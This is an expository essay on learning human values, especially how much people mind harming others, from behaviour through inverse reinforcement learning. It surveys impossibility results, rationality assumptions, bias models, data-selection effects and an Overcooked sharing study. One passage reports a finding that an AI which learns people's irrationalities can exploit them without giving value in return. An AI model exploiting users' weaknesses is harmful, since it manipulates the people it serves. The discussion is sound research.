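Observing people choose between two empty corridors of different lengths would help. If they like saving time and usually take the shorter one, their beta must be positive there. If beta is the same everywhere, it is also positive around bystanders, and w must be above 2. A planner that followed its values in empty corridors and acted against them whenever another person appeared would still fit the record, but describing it takes an extra clause, so simplicity now counts against it. The modest assumption that people like saving time, together with a uniform planner, is therefore enough to recover the sign of w. But real planners are not uniform. The same person may be sensible about money and irrational about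 cigarettes, so an observer who assumes uniformity will sometimes be wrong.

Including people's words and reactions does not remove the problem, because speaking and rebuking are also behaviour. An inverted planner would make someone who wanted to praise cruelty condemn it instead. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) gives a less exotic example, in which a machine could explain all human writing by assuming that writers are always rational and choose their words for effect, like a dishonest politician. The machine would then predict every condemnation of violence without treating any of them as evidence of what people value.

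### Russell's reply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply. These are assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is. In their version, "ought" refers only to the person's own reward function, so the gap between "is" and "ought" is narrower than in ethics. They do not think the task is hopeless, because people constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes and often agree. Since the theorem also applies to human observers, they infer that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation.

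Russell discussed the paper on the Future of Life Institute's podcast and denied that recovering preferences from behaviour is fundamentally impossible. His example was the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who smiled and shook his fists in triumph when he won and was angry with himself when he lost. Logically, Russell said, Kasparov might have wanted to lose every game. In that case, which corresponds to the pair (−p, −R), his decision-making would have to be so perverse that he kept playing the best move by mistake, and his attempts to look unhappy about winning would have to go wrong in the same way.

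Russell traced the idea to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who called the general problem radical interpretation. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that Davidson's interpreter must work out what a person believes, wants and means from behaviour alone. Russell objects that the inverted reading destroys the meaning of the word "preference". If a player resigns every time he could give checkmate in one move, it makes no sense to say that he wants to win. If someone is offered a lump of coal or a $1,000 bill and takes the money, it would be "daft" to say that they prefer the coal and are too stupid to choose it. Russell therefore proposes assuming minimal rationality, which means that when a choice is obvious, people generally make it. An observer can begin with those easy choices and work back to harder ones.

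This reply doesn't refute the theorem, which applies to an observer who assumes nothing about the planner. Russell explicitly assumes something about the planner, and Armstrong's own list of normative assumptions includes nearly the same thing, that "people are at least weakly rational". The appeal to meaning doesn't change this. Perhaps part of what it means to want something is to take it when it is easy to take. An observer who uses "want" that way will dismiss the inverted Kasparov, but the observer learned that usage from other speakers and couldn't have found it in a record of chess games. Russell told the podcast, "I don't think we radically disagree", and called the difference a matter of emphasis.

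Minimal rationality rules out the inverted planner, but not the greedy planner with a reward for whatever the person did, because such a person makes the best choice every time, whether or not it is obvious. Under that interpretation, Lee Sedol wanted to lose. To avoid this conclusion, Russell also needs to know which choices are too hard for people, and he accepts that this is a matter for psychology.

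The choice in the corridor requires no calculation, so minimal rationality supports the conclusion that the people who wait would rather wait. It also suggests that the 5% who shove would rather shove. Russell would not want to apply the assumption so strictly, since he also mentions people who lose their temper and later wish they hadn't. His word "generally" allows that the 5% either prefer to shove or act against their preferences, so the assumption establishes what most people prefer but does not explain the shoving.

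### How many assumptions are enough?

Armstrong argues that it is easy to exclude any particular bad account of human behaviour, but that a vast number of others remain, many of them simpler than the truth. He was replying to a reader of his post who thought a handful of examples would be enough. That morning the reader had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich when they could have stabbed themselves with it. The reader argued that this one choice rules out the inverted reward function and many other harmful ones. Armstrong replied that by the time someone had added enough examples to exclude every bad account, they would have written out the correct reward function by hand.

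Armstrong's 2020 post describes an optimistic and a pessimistic case. In the optimistic case, people label a few examples of preferences and biases, and the machine generalises from them well enough to treat psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels as information about human wants, from which it learns the rest. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. The moral preference for purity, for instance, seems to reuse part of the emotion of disgust. The machine would read a psychology paper and learn only that a certain person had written it. More intelligence would not help, just as a perfect reasoner would still misclassify photographs if somebody had labelled them wrongly.

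Sammy Martin, commenting on the post, suggested using the difference between what people do and what they approve of. The idea is that a person who shoves someone and then disapproves of shoving has the same preferences both times, so the difference must come from a bias in one of the two responses. Martin accepted that somebody would still have to say what counts as a bias, but thought the comparison might reduce the number of labels needed. Armstrong called the suggestion useful, though it also assumes that people's preferences stay the same when they switch from acting to judging.

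### Looking inside the head

Armstrong and Mindermann sketch another way forward in an appendix, using a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which is consistent with two motives that are opposites in this hand. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a big pot, and have judged from his manner that he would.

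Alice's reasoning would show her motive. If she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above one half, she wants the money. If she estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below one half, she wants Bob. The proposal is to learn people's motives from how they make their choices as well as from the choices themselves.

This approach no longer relies on behaviour alone. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* contrasts Davidson with another philosopher, David Lewis, whose interpreter starts from all the physical facts about a person, including facts about the brain. Alice's case is easy because her program labels one quantity as an estimate from the cards and another as an estimate from Bob's behaviour. Neurons have no such labels, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone would have to work out what each part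 of the brain represents.

Armstrong develops this difficulty in a follow-up post, also called *Learning human preferences*. Suppose a diagram of someone's mind shows three connected modules. The modules must still be labelled "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector", and the first two labels can often be swapped without changing the diagram. Armstrong suggests adding richer requirements, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting indicate anger, and each of these requirements is another normative assumption.

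One commenter on that post argued that the simplest description of human behaviour may include goals, because they make the description shorter. This would count against Conjecture 9. The commenter's example was ice hockey, where the teams change ends for the second period. An observer who has separated what a team wants from how it plays can describe the new period by changing one fact, while an observer who has not separated them has to start again. Armstrong answered that the split may seem natural only to creatures who already have a theory of mind, but agreed that the question is worth testing.

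### What stronger assumptions allow

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer watching someone who is still finding out what is best. One version assumes only a minimal form of rationality, in which the person's average regret shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which action is best by guessing that it is whatever the person did last. But the paper proves that no method can reliably learn how much better that action is. If people shove at first and gradually stop, the observer can learn that w is above 2 but not whether it is 3 or 30, because people might stop just as quickly in either case.

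If the observer instead assumes that the person's choices settle into the Boltzmann-rational pattern with a known beta, the observer can infer the size of the rewards from how often the person takes each action, up to a constant that the observer has to set. This stronger conclusion depends on a much stronger assumption about how people choose.

A learner's actions can also fail to show whether the learner is biased or in different circumstances. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) compares a learner who misperceives the rewards it receives with an unbiased learner in an environment where the rewards really are as the biased learner perceives them. Both update the same initial beliefs in the same way, so they act alike. The paper proves that no method based on actions alone can reliably tell them apart, however long the record. Similarly, someone who overestimates how much a shove hurts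 would behave like an accurate observer in a place where shoves hurt more.

Even if an agent is perfectly rational, an observer cannot always predict what it will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies people observing an AI, the reverse of the situation here, but its mathematics applies to any agent that acts on a model of the world. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent knows the effects of its actions in familiar surroundings and picks the best one, and that the observer can see how well each outcome serves the agent's goal. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies, and two different models of the disease match everything the observer has seen. Once another drug fixes everyone's blood pressure, one model gives the treatments success rates of 20%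 and 80%, and the other gives them 80% and 40%. The observer cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose because its beliefs are hidden, as its values were in the earlier examples.

They also ask what an observer can learn about the agent's view of harm, meaning that someone would have been better off under a different decision. Behaviour and its results can narrow down how much harm the agent believes it is causing, but they leave its belief about whether it is being fair almost entirely open. The result about harm is encouraging, but it concerns a belief about consequences, and a torturer may judge very accurately how much harm he causes without thinking it wrong.

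Other researchers try to supply the missing assumption as data. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept Armstrong and Mindermann's result and train a system on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind them. The system learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without an explicit planner. Given enough examples, it is guaranteed to make the best possible guess for behaviour of the same kind. In simulated robot tasks, it could often infer the goal from very poor demonstrations. The guarantee no longer holds if people behave differently after training from how they did in the examples.

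Skipping the planner may also be safer. In *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, Armstrong (2022) reports that he and Rebecca Gorman modelled a recommendation system that knew varying amounts about its users. They concluded that an AI is more dangerous when it knows people's irrationalities than when it knows their values, because it can exploit the irrationalities without giving anything of value in return. A system that learns rewards from labelled examples has less need to model human weaknesses in detail, though it may still learn to.

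Labels for how much people mind hurting others are hard to get. An experimenter can know what people are trying to do by setting them a task, such as moving a block to a target, but cannot assign them a value of w. To train a system to recognise how much someone minds hurting others, researchers would need recordings of people whose feelings about it they already knew from another source.

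## How noise and bias change the values inferred

Even if Russell is right that people generally take the better option when the choice is easy, they still make mistakes, and a learner has to assume something about those mistakes. Some are random, as when a person in a hurry misjudges a gap and knocks into somebody. Others are systematic and push choices in the same direction each time, as when people give too little weight to later consequences or believe something false. A person can also lose control and do something they reject both before and afterwards, such as hitting someone in anger. A learner that mistakes one of these kinds of mistake for another will misjudge how much people mind the harm.

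### Careful and careless people

The Boltzmann model treats every mistake as random. Since 5% of people shove, the model gives w = 2 + 2.94/beta, so how bad the learner infers the shove to be depends on the beta it assumes.

| Beta assumed | w inferred from the 5% | Share predicted to shove if it saved 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (careful people) | 2.98 | 96% |
| 1 | 4.94 | 28% |
| 0.5 (careless people) | 7.89 | 13% |

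People who choose carefully will wait nineteen times out of twenty even if they mind shoving someone only a little more than the delay. People who choose carelessly must mind shoving much more to wait that often.

An observer could estimate beta by also watching the same people in a corridor where shoving saves 4 units, then checking which row's value in the last column matches what they do. This works only if people's mistakes follow the Boltzmann pattern, and much of the research since 2015 is about what happens when they don't.

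### Temptation and false belief

Treating mistakes as random noise works poorly for someone who makes the same mistake every day. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a daily smoker who wants to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what they value. Evans and colleagues built a learner that estimates preferences, beliefs and biases together.

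Hyperbolic discounting is a form of present bias. It multiplies a reward that is d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets the strength of the bias. Someone with this bias prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. In a simulated town, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and she gives in and eats there. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The learner calculates how probable many combinations of tastes, beliefs, k, random noise and foresight are, given the route.

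In one test, the learner saw a person choose donuts for two meals and the cafe for one. It gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe. A learner that didn't allow for present bias concluded that the person preferred donuts, and had to treat the cafe visit as noise. Evans and colleagues showed the same three meals to 50 people, and 54% of them, give or take 7 points, thought the person preferred the cafe. That range includes an even split, so the result is weak evidence that people reason as the learner does, but it does show that many people don't simply count choices. Evans and colleagues also wanted a better standard than human opinion for judging such learners.

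False beliefs add a further possibility. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have wanted noodles and not known.

Present bias affects estimates of harm whenever the harm comes later than the gain. Suppose the bystander's injury appears one step after the shove, and k is 1, so people give it half its proper weight when they choose. The 5% then implies that w/2 is 4.94, so w is 9.89. A learner that assumes people weigh the future fully would infer that w is 4.94 and conclude that they mind the injury half as much as they actually do.

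### A blow struck in anger

Hitting someone in a rage can resemble Alice's donut, with relief now and regret later. Evans and colleagues' model gives each restaurant one reward on arrival and another a step later, and it could represent hitting someone in the same way. A man who crosses the street to avoid someone who provokes him is then behaving like Beth. His detour is evidence that he doesn't want to hit the other man, although he may only be afraid of losing the fight. If he did hit him, remorse afterwards would also be evidence that he hadn't wanted to.

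A person in a rage may not be weighing anything. Suppose that 4 people in every 100 lose their temper in the corridor and shove someone regardless of how wrong they think shoving is, and that only 1 of the other 96 shoves. Among those 96, the odds against shoving are 95 to 1, which gives w = 6.55 with a beta of 1. A learner that treats all five shoves as ordinary noise infers a w of only 4.94.

The error grows with the seriousness of the harm. In the Boltzmann model, people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. If they gave killing a weight of 20, they would kill for a gain of 2 units about once in 66 million opportunities. But if rage led to a killing once in a thousand opportunities, however much people abhorred it, the learner would infer a weight of 8.91. It would infer almost exactly the same weight if the true one were 50 or 500, because killings in rage would still happen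 just as often.

### Learning the bias from data

A designer who builds in one bias may choose the wrong one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner built to account only for present bias might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

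Shah and colleagues tried to learn how a person plans. They simulated people looking for rewards on small grids. Some planned perfectly, while others were present-biased, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping off course. Each type also had a version that made random errors. The researchers trained a neural network to model the person's planning by giving it the true rewards in 7,000 cases, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 new cases. They scored each method by how much of the possible reward a machine would collect for the person if it acted on the inferred rewards.

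| Assumption about the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| People are Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from cases with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned without known rewards, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learned without known rewards or that starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. Without anything to keep the planner close to rational, the network learned almost nothing useful about rewards.

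Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximating planning with a neural network was far larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their full results are more favourable to the learned planner than that. An exact calculation that assumed perfect planning did better mainly for simulated people who made no random errors, and real people make them. For a person who planned perfectly, the exact calculation scored 98.1% and the learned planner 86.9%. But the exact calculation scored only 8.7% when an otherwise perfect planner made random errors, and it averaged 71.9% over all the simulated people.

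The method also assumes that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. That assumption would fail for someone who is calm during one task and furious during the next.

### When irrationality helps

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that, contrary to their expectations, a perfectly rational person is often not the easiest to learn from.

In one study, researchers used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the learner's answer. They took the standard calculation for a perfect planner and changed one part at a time to produce random noise, overconfidence about controlling events, optimism, pessimism, loss aversion and several kinds of short-sightedness. They then told the learner exactly which irrationality the person had. In 20 small random worlds, each with 64 possible reward functions, the learner watched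 the person for up to 30 steps. At some strength, every type of irrationality except loss aversion let the learner infer the reward function better than it could from a rational person.

In the corridor, suppose w could be 3, 5 or 8. A perfectly rational person waits in all three cases, so the learner can't tell which value is right. Boltzmann-rational people with a beta of 1 shove 27%, 5% or 0.2% of the time, so the learner can identify the value with enough observations. Chan and colleagues proved a general version of this for a single choice between two actions. The learner can infer how strong a preference is from random mistakes because people make fewer of them when more is at stake.

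Short-sightedness had a similar effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they wanted, so their behaviour gave the learner almost no information about the reward. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed overtook by leaving the road. This difference gave the learner about half the information it needed to identify the reward.

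All this depends on the learner knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the learner treat every bias as Boltzmann noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted person walked to a small nearby reward without noticing a larger, more distant one. The learner concluded that the distant reward couldn't be much better. If a factory owner never thought far enough ahead to see that the waste would poison a village, a learner would make the same mistake and conclude that the owner didn't mind poisoning it.

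The learner often needed only a rough model of the person's bias. A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better, in many cases, than one that made the Boltzmann assumption. So did a learner that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness. These were simulations, mostly of very small worlds, but they suggest that a learner that models people as short-sighted doesn't need an exact measurement of their short-sightedness.

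### How wrong can the model be?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out mathematically which wrong assumptions about how people choose still leave the inferred reward usable. If the reward only has to pick out the best policies, a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality succeeds whenever people take every action sometimes and the best action most often. In the corridor, people who prefer to wait only have to wait more than half the time. If the reward has to rank all policies correctly, that learner can be wrong only about beta. If a learner assumes that people always choose perfectly, any error in that assumption can make the inferred reward unusable.

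A wrong beta does no damage here, although it moved w from 2.98 to 7.89 in the corridor, because it only changes the scale of the rewards. If people's real beta is 3 and the learner assumes 1, it triples the reward for shoving from −0.98 to −2.94, and waiting still ranks above shoving. But the ranking can be wrong when the gain changes, because the learner took the value of time as given and put the entire error into w. It will infer that people prefer to wait even when shoving would save 4 units of time, although 96% of them would shove. A learner that also estimated the value of time, by watching people with different gains, would triple both values and correctly infer that hurting the bystander matters 2.98 times as much as one unit of time.

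Errors about the discount factor or the world model are more serious. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that if either is wrong, the learner can't be sure of finding even the best policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies alike, to 1. They showed that however small the error in the discount factor or the world model, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be within a distance of less than 0.5 from the true one.

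Reshaping causes this. Suppose the learner assumes a gamma of 0.90. It can add 1,000 units to the reward for leaving the situation where the hurt bystander is in view, and subtract 900 from the reward for the shove that leads there, without changing any prediction. If people's real gamma is 0.91, the later 1,000 is worth 910 at the moment of choice, which leaves 10 units in favour of shoving and outweighs a w of 4.94.

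This is a worst case, and few designers would allow rewards of 1,000 that nearly cancel. If the only unknown is the penalty for seeing the hurt bystander, changing gamma from 0.90 to 0.91 moves the estimate only from 5.49 to 5.43. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the candidate rewards may avoid their negative results. But the designer then has to be sure that the true reward is still among the candidates, which is hard, as the example of the machine with no feature for harm showed.

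### Imperfect demonstrators in 2026

Recent experiments with real people give some reason to think that the worst case is not typical. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game. Their model allows for people planning further ahead at some moments than at others. It correctly predicted 64.7% of actions at the crossing and 71.8% in the driving game, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for standard adversarial IRL. But the reward it inferred was consistent with the one the standard method inferred, so modelling planning better did not much change the account of what people wanted. The games awarded points, however, which gave players a clear goal, and nobody could really get hurt.

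If the learner's model of the demonstrator is wrong, more demonstrations don't correct it. Villin and colleagues extended their guarantees to demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about their goal, or who act more or less randomly than the learner assumes. The learner's usual error shrinks as it sees more demonstrations, but an additional error remains however many it sees, proportional to how far the demonstrators fall short of their own best.

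*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids modelling the mistakes. The designer states only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, and the learner keeps every reward that respects all the limits. Suppose people in the corridor shove 5% of the time, and the designer says they lose at most 0.2 on average compared with the best behaviour. If w is above 2, always waiting is best and they lose 0.05 × (w − 2), so w can't be above 6. If w is below 2, always shoving is best and they lose 0.95 × (2 − w), so w can't be below about 1.79.

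Each new demonstrator can narrow the range of possible rewards, even if none of them behaves well. Kim and colleagues proved that a sufficiently varied set of imperfect demonstrators can reveal the same rewards as a perfect one. They also constructed cases in which their own method can get arbitrarily close to the right answer, while maximum-entropy IRL and methods that rank demonstrators from better to worse stay wrong by a fixed amount.

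The guarantee holds only if the stated limits are true. Suppose w is 4.94 and the learner also watches a rougher crowd, half of whom shove. That crowd loses 1.47 on average. If the designer assumes that it loses at most 1, the learner will rule out every w above 4, including the true one. To set the limit correctly, the designer needs to know how badly the crowd behaves by its own standards, which is close to what the learner was supposed to find out.

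Some decisions look like mistakes because the record is incomplete. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a doctor may act on something that never reaches the patient's file, which makes a good decision look bad. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions appear optimal. This is a sensible way to treat experts, but in the corridor it would also make shoving look justified when people shoved because they didn't care.

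### Which way the errors push

If a learner always assumes a beta of 1, full weight on the future, accurate beliefs and a complete record, it will infer a w of 4.94 whenever it sees 5% of people shove. The w people actually hold depends on why those 5% shoved and the rest waited.

| What the learner doesn't know | The w people actually hold | How the estimate of 4.94 makes harm look |
|---|---|---|
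| People imagine the injury as twice as bad as it is | 2.47 | Worse than they hold it to be |
| People choose more carefully than it assumes (beta is 3) | 2.98 | Worse |
| Three of every five shoves pushed someone clear of a falling ladder | 5.86 | More acceptable |
| Four of every five shoves came from lost tempers | 6.55 | More acceptable |
| People choose more carelessly than it assumes (beta is 0.5) | 7.89 | More acceptable |
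| People imagine the injury as half as bad as it is | 9.89 | More acceptable |
| The injury comes later, and people give it half weight | 9.89 | More acceptable |

Harm looks too acceptable when the learner treats a shove as a choice made with full knowledge and self-control, and it wasn't one. Harm looks too bad when people hold back for a reason the learner has missed, such as an exaggerated fear of injury. The two kinds of error needn't cancel out. Anger, haste and short-sightedness are common causes of harm, and all of them make it look more acceptable than people think it is. (Deliberate cruelty is a separate problem, because a person who enjoys hurting others isn't making a mistake.)

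A designer might therefore choose a low beta as a margin of safety. With a beta of 0.5, the learner infers a w of 7.89, which gives some protection against underestimating the harm. But if people are in fact careful, this estimate is too high. A machine using it would not push past a bystander for a gain of 6 units, perhaps to reach someone who had collapsed at the far end, although with a real beta of 3 nearly everyone in the corridor would do so.

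## Learning from selfish, violent and cruel people

People who lose their temper or misjudge a gap in traffic do harm they would rather not have done. Others do harm on purpose and would do it again. An AI that watches them and infers that they don't mind hurting people, or that they enjoy it, may be right. Correcting for bias and noise won't remove the cruelty from its estimate of what they want, because cruelty is part of what they want.

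### Harm as a means and harm as an end

A robber who knocks someone down to get a wallet wants the money. If the wallet were lying on the pavement, the robber would pick it up and leave its owner alone. A sadist wants the owner to suffer, and may not take the wallet. Sadism, envy and malice are antisocial preferences, meaning preferences for another person's loss or suffering.

A single assault seldom reveals the motive. In the corridor, where shoving saves 2 units of time, someone who is indifferent to the bystander has a w of 0 and shoves 88% of the time if beta is 1. Someone who enjoys hurting people might have a w of −3 and shove 99% of the time. The two are much easier to tell apart when harm brings no other benefit. Suppose the bystander is off to one side, so that shoving takes 2 extra units of time. The indifferent person now shoves only 12% of the time, while the sadist still shoves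 73% of the time.

An observer can look for the same separation elsewhere. A robber who only wants money has no reason to use a knife when he could pick a pocket, or to keep kicking once he has the money. But harm can also serve a purpose that a camera doesn't show. The robber may keep kicking so that the victim can't follow, or to impress an accomplice. Suppose a gang member minds hurting people a little, with a w of 2, but being feared is worth 5 units to him. He shoves exactly as often as a sadist with a w of −3. A learner with no feature for reputation will classify him as a sadist and predict that he will hurt people even when nobody is watching.

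Envy is harder to detect from behaviour, because an envious person might never harm anyone. He may be just as happy if a rival's house burns down by accident as if he had set the fire himself. The best evidence of his envy would be that he saw the fire start and didn't call for help.

A helpful machine could find the robber another source of money, as Russell's robot would help the corrupt passport official pay for school, but it could not give the sadist what he wants without somebody suffering. Estimating w cannot settle whether the sadist's wish should count at all.

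A torturer's choices are good evidence about what causes pain, because hurting someone on purpose requires knowing what they mind. This evidence could help a machine build the feature for harm assumed in the corridor example. But the torturer gives that feature a positive value, and a machine that learned only from torturers would do the same.

### How common violence is, and how often people record it

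Serious violence is rare. The world had 5.1 intentional homicides for every 100,000 people in 2024, down from 5.9 in 2015, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Peace, justice and strong institutions*. Regional rates in 2024 ranged from 0.9 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia to 19.3 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Wars killed at least 37,163 civilians in 2025.

Less serious violence is more common. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports the results of an official US survey in which people describe crimes against them, whether or not they told the police. In 2024, 1.45% of people aged 12 or older were victims of at least one rape, sexual assault, robbery or assault, including threats and attempts. There were 23.3 such incidents per 1,000 people, or 8.9 excluding simple assault, the least serious category.

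These figures are rates per year, whereas the 5% in the corridor is a rate per opportunity. If the average American met ten people a day, 23.3 incidents per 1,000 people would be about one per 157,000 encounters. In most encounters there is nothing to gain from violence, so this rate can't simply replace the 5%, but it suggests that a camera following ordinary people around would record very little violence.

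A machine that learned from the news would see much more, because journalists report the killing and not the uneventful day that everybody else in the town had. Suppose someone edits the corridor footage, keeping every shove but only one in twenty of the occasions when people waited. Shoves now make up 51% of the footage, and the estimate of w falls from 4.94 to 1.95. In general, if the editor is k times as likely to keep a shove as a wait, then with beta at 1

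estimated w = true w − log(k).

If k is 1,000, the estimate is −1.96, so the machine infers that people like hurting bystanders. More of the same footage would only increase its confidence in that inference.

A machine given k could add log(k) back and recover the right answer. For news reports, it could estimate k by comparing the number of killings in the papers with the official count. Fiction has no such k, because its murders never happened. A detective series set in a small town may include more killings than a real one would see in a century, and their frequency depends on what viewers will watch. Even people who know this may not fully correct for it. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) lists media coverage and personal experience of violence among the influences on how safe people feel.

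Police records, by contrast, understate violence. Tapp and Coen found that victims or witnesses reported 48% of violent incidents to the police in 2024, and only 24% of rapes and sexual assaults. The FBI's figures, which come from police agencies, show 362.9 violent offences per 100,000 people in 2024 and 327.6 in 2025 (WYDaily, 2026). The survey's rate without simple assault is equivalent to 890 per 100,000 people aged 12 or older. The two sources define and count crimes differently, but the police clearly never hear about a great deal of violence. Much of it happens at home, and partners or relatives committed almost 60% of the intentional killings of women in 2024. A machine learning from newspapers and police files could therefore overestimate how often strangers kill each other and underestimate how often men hit their wives.

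### An agent that learned not to share

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what IRL would learn from an accurate record of how a group of people behave, using selfishness rather than violence. They argue that an AI should learn the values of the community it works in by observing it, instead of having one universal code built in. In the University of Washington's account of the research, Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist on the team, compares this to how children learn values, which he says are "more 'caught' than 'taught.'"

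The team recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks work in separate halves of a kitchen in 60-second rounds. To earn 10 points, a cook puts three onions in a pot, fills a bowl with the soup and delivers it. The cook on the left has onions close to the stove, while the cook on the right has to walk much further for them. The cook on the left can help by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two halves, but this takes time that could have gone into making another soup.

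Participants played the first round on the easier side. They didn't know that the other cook was a bot, which called for help whenever it walked past the bridge empty-handed. Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. Everyone then played a round on the harder side, where the bot helped half of them. Those who got help shared more when they returned to the easier side, while the others shared about as much as before.

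Oliveira and colleagues cut the first-round recordings into 2,958 demonstrations to train their agents, each beginning when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it down. Only 476 ended at the bridge. The researchers then used a neural-network version of maximum-entropy IRL to learn four reward functions, two from the Latino and White players and two from extreme cases in which the cook shares either every onion or none.

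The researchers compared the agents by a sharing ratio, which is the average reward an agent assigns to the steps of sharing an onion divided by the average reward it assigns to the steps of cooking with it. The agent trained on constant sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the agents trained on Latino and White players. The agent trained on players' refusals to share had the lowest ratio and learned not to share.

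This last agent matters most for learning about harm. IRL worked as well for it as for the others, because the algorithm finds whatever reward fits the behaviour and has no reason to prefer generosity. Had the players spent the round spoiling each other's soup, the same procedure would presumably have produced an agent that spoils soup. Oliveira and colleagues recognise the danger. They warn that an agent could pick up prejudice and discrimination from the group it observes, and suggest filtering what it learns from and what it does. But whoever designs the filter must already know which behaviour to remove. (Children who catch selfishness from their friends usually get some teaching as well.)

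The learned rewards carried over when Oliveira and colleagues tested the agents in six new kitchen layouts without retraining them. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of the layouts, more steps in two, and about the same number in one. In every layout, the agent trained on Latino players had a higher sharing ratio than the one trained on White players. This is some evidence that the agents had learned more than a particular route across the kitchen.

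The final test replaced onions with money. A richer agent started with 5 units and a poorer agent with 2. Over 100 steps, both paid expenses of 1 or 2 units per step. On irregular paydays, the richer agent received 5, 10 or 15 units and the poorer agent received 2. At each step, the richer agent could keep its money or give 1 unit away, and it was penalised if its balance reached zero. It gave money away more often when it had the Latino players' rewards than when it had the White players' rewards.

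That result is weaker evidence of a general value of generosity than it sounds, because the researchers, not the agents, matched onions to money. They turned "other agent has onion" into "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" into "I have the resource" by hand, then copied the learned values across. Every agent gave "I have the resource" a value of 1. The value of "other agent has the resource" was 0 for the agent trained on not sharing, 0.08 for the one trained on White players, 0.27 for the one trained on Latino players and 1 for the one trained on constant sharing. Given those values, it is unsurprising that the agent trained on Latino players gave more than the one trained on White players.

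Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that hand-made features can introduce bias. They also didn't ask their participants to play the donation game, so they can't say whether the agents generalised as the people would have. They mention research in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. Oliveira and colleagues matched the features by hand, which supplied the kind of link that a machine also needs to generalise from shoving to poisoning.

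The experiment also had very low stakes. Participants received a flat $2 however many soups they made, so they lost only points by sharing, and keeping an onion is much less serious than hurting someone.

### Several kinds of people in one record

Individual players varied widely around the averages of 0.24 and 0.14. The standard deviation was 0.28 among Latino players and 0.21 among White players, both at least twice the gap between the averages. An agent trained on a group's combined behaviour may not behave like any one member of the group.

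The combined estimate can be badly wrong about harm. The w of 4.94 assumes that everyone in the corridor has the same reward. But 5% of people would also shove if 5.7% were indifferent to the bystander and everyone else never shoved, since 88% of the indifferent people would shove, and 88% of 5.7% is 5%. The result would also be 5% if 5% of people were sadists with a w of −3 and everyone else never shoved. These three populations would behave differently if the situation changed.

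| Population | Shove when it saves 2 units | Shove when it saves 8 | Shove when it costs 2 | Shove again, among those who shoved once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a w of 4.94 | 5% | 95.5% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 5.7% are indifferent, the rest never shove | 5% | 5.7% | 0.7% | 88% |
| 5% are sadists, the rest never shove | 5% | 5% | 3.7% | 99% |

If a machine assumed the first population but the second was real, it would predict that nearly everyone shoves for a gain of 8, and would be wrong about nine people in ten. If it acted on its estimate, it would shove for any gain above 4.94 units and treat this as what people want, although more than 94% of them would never shove for any gain.

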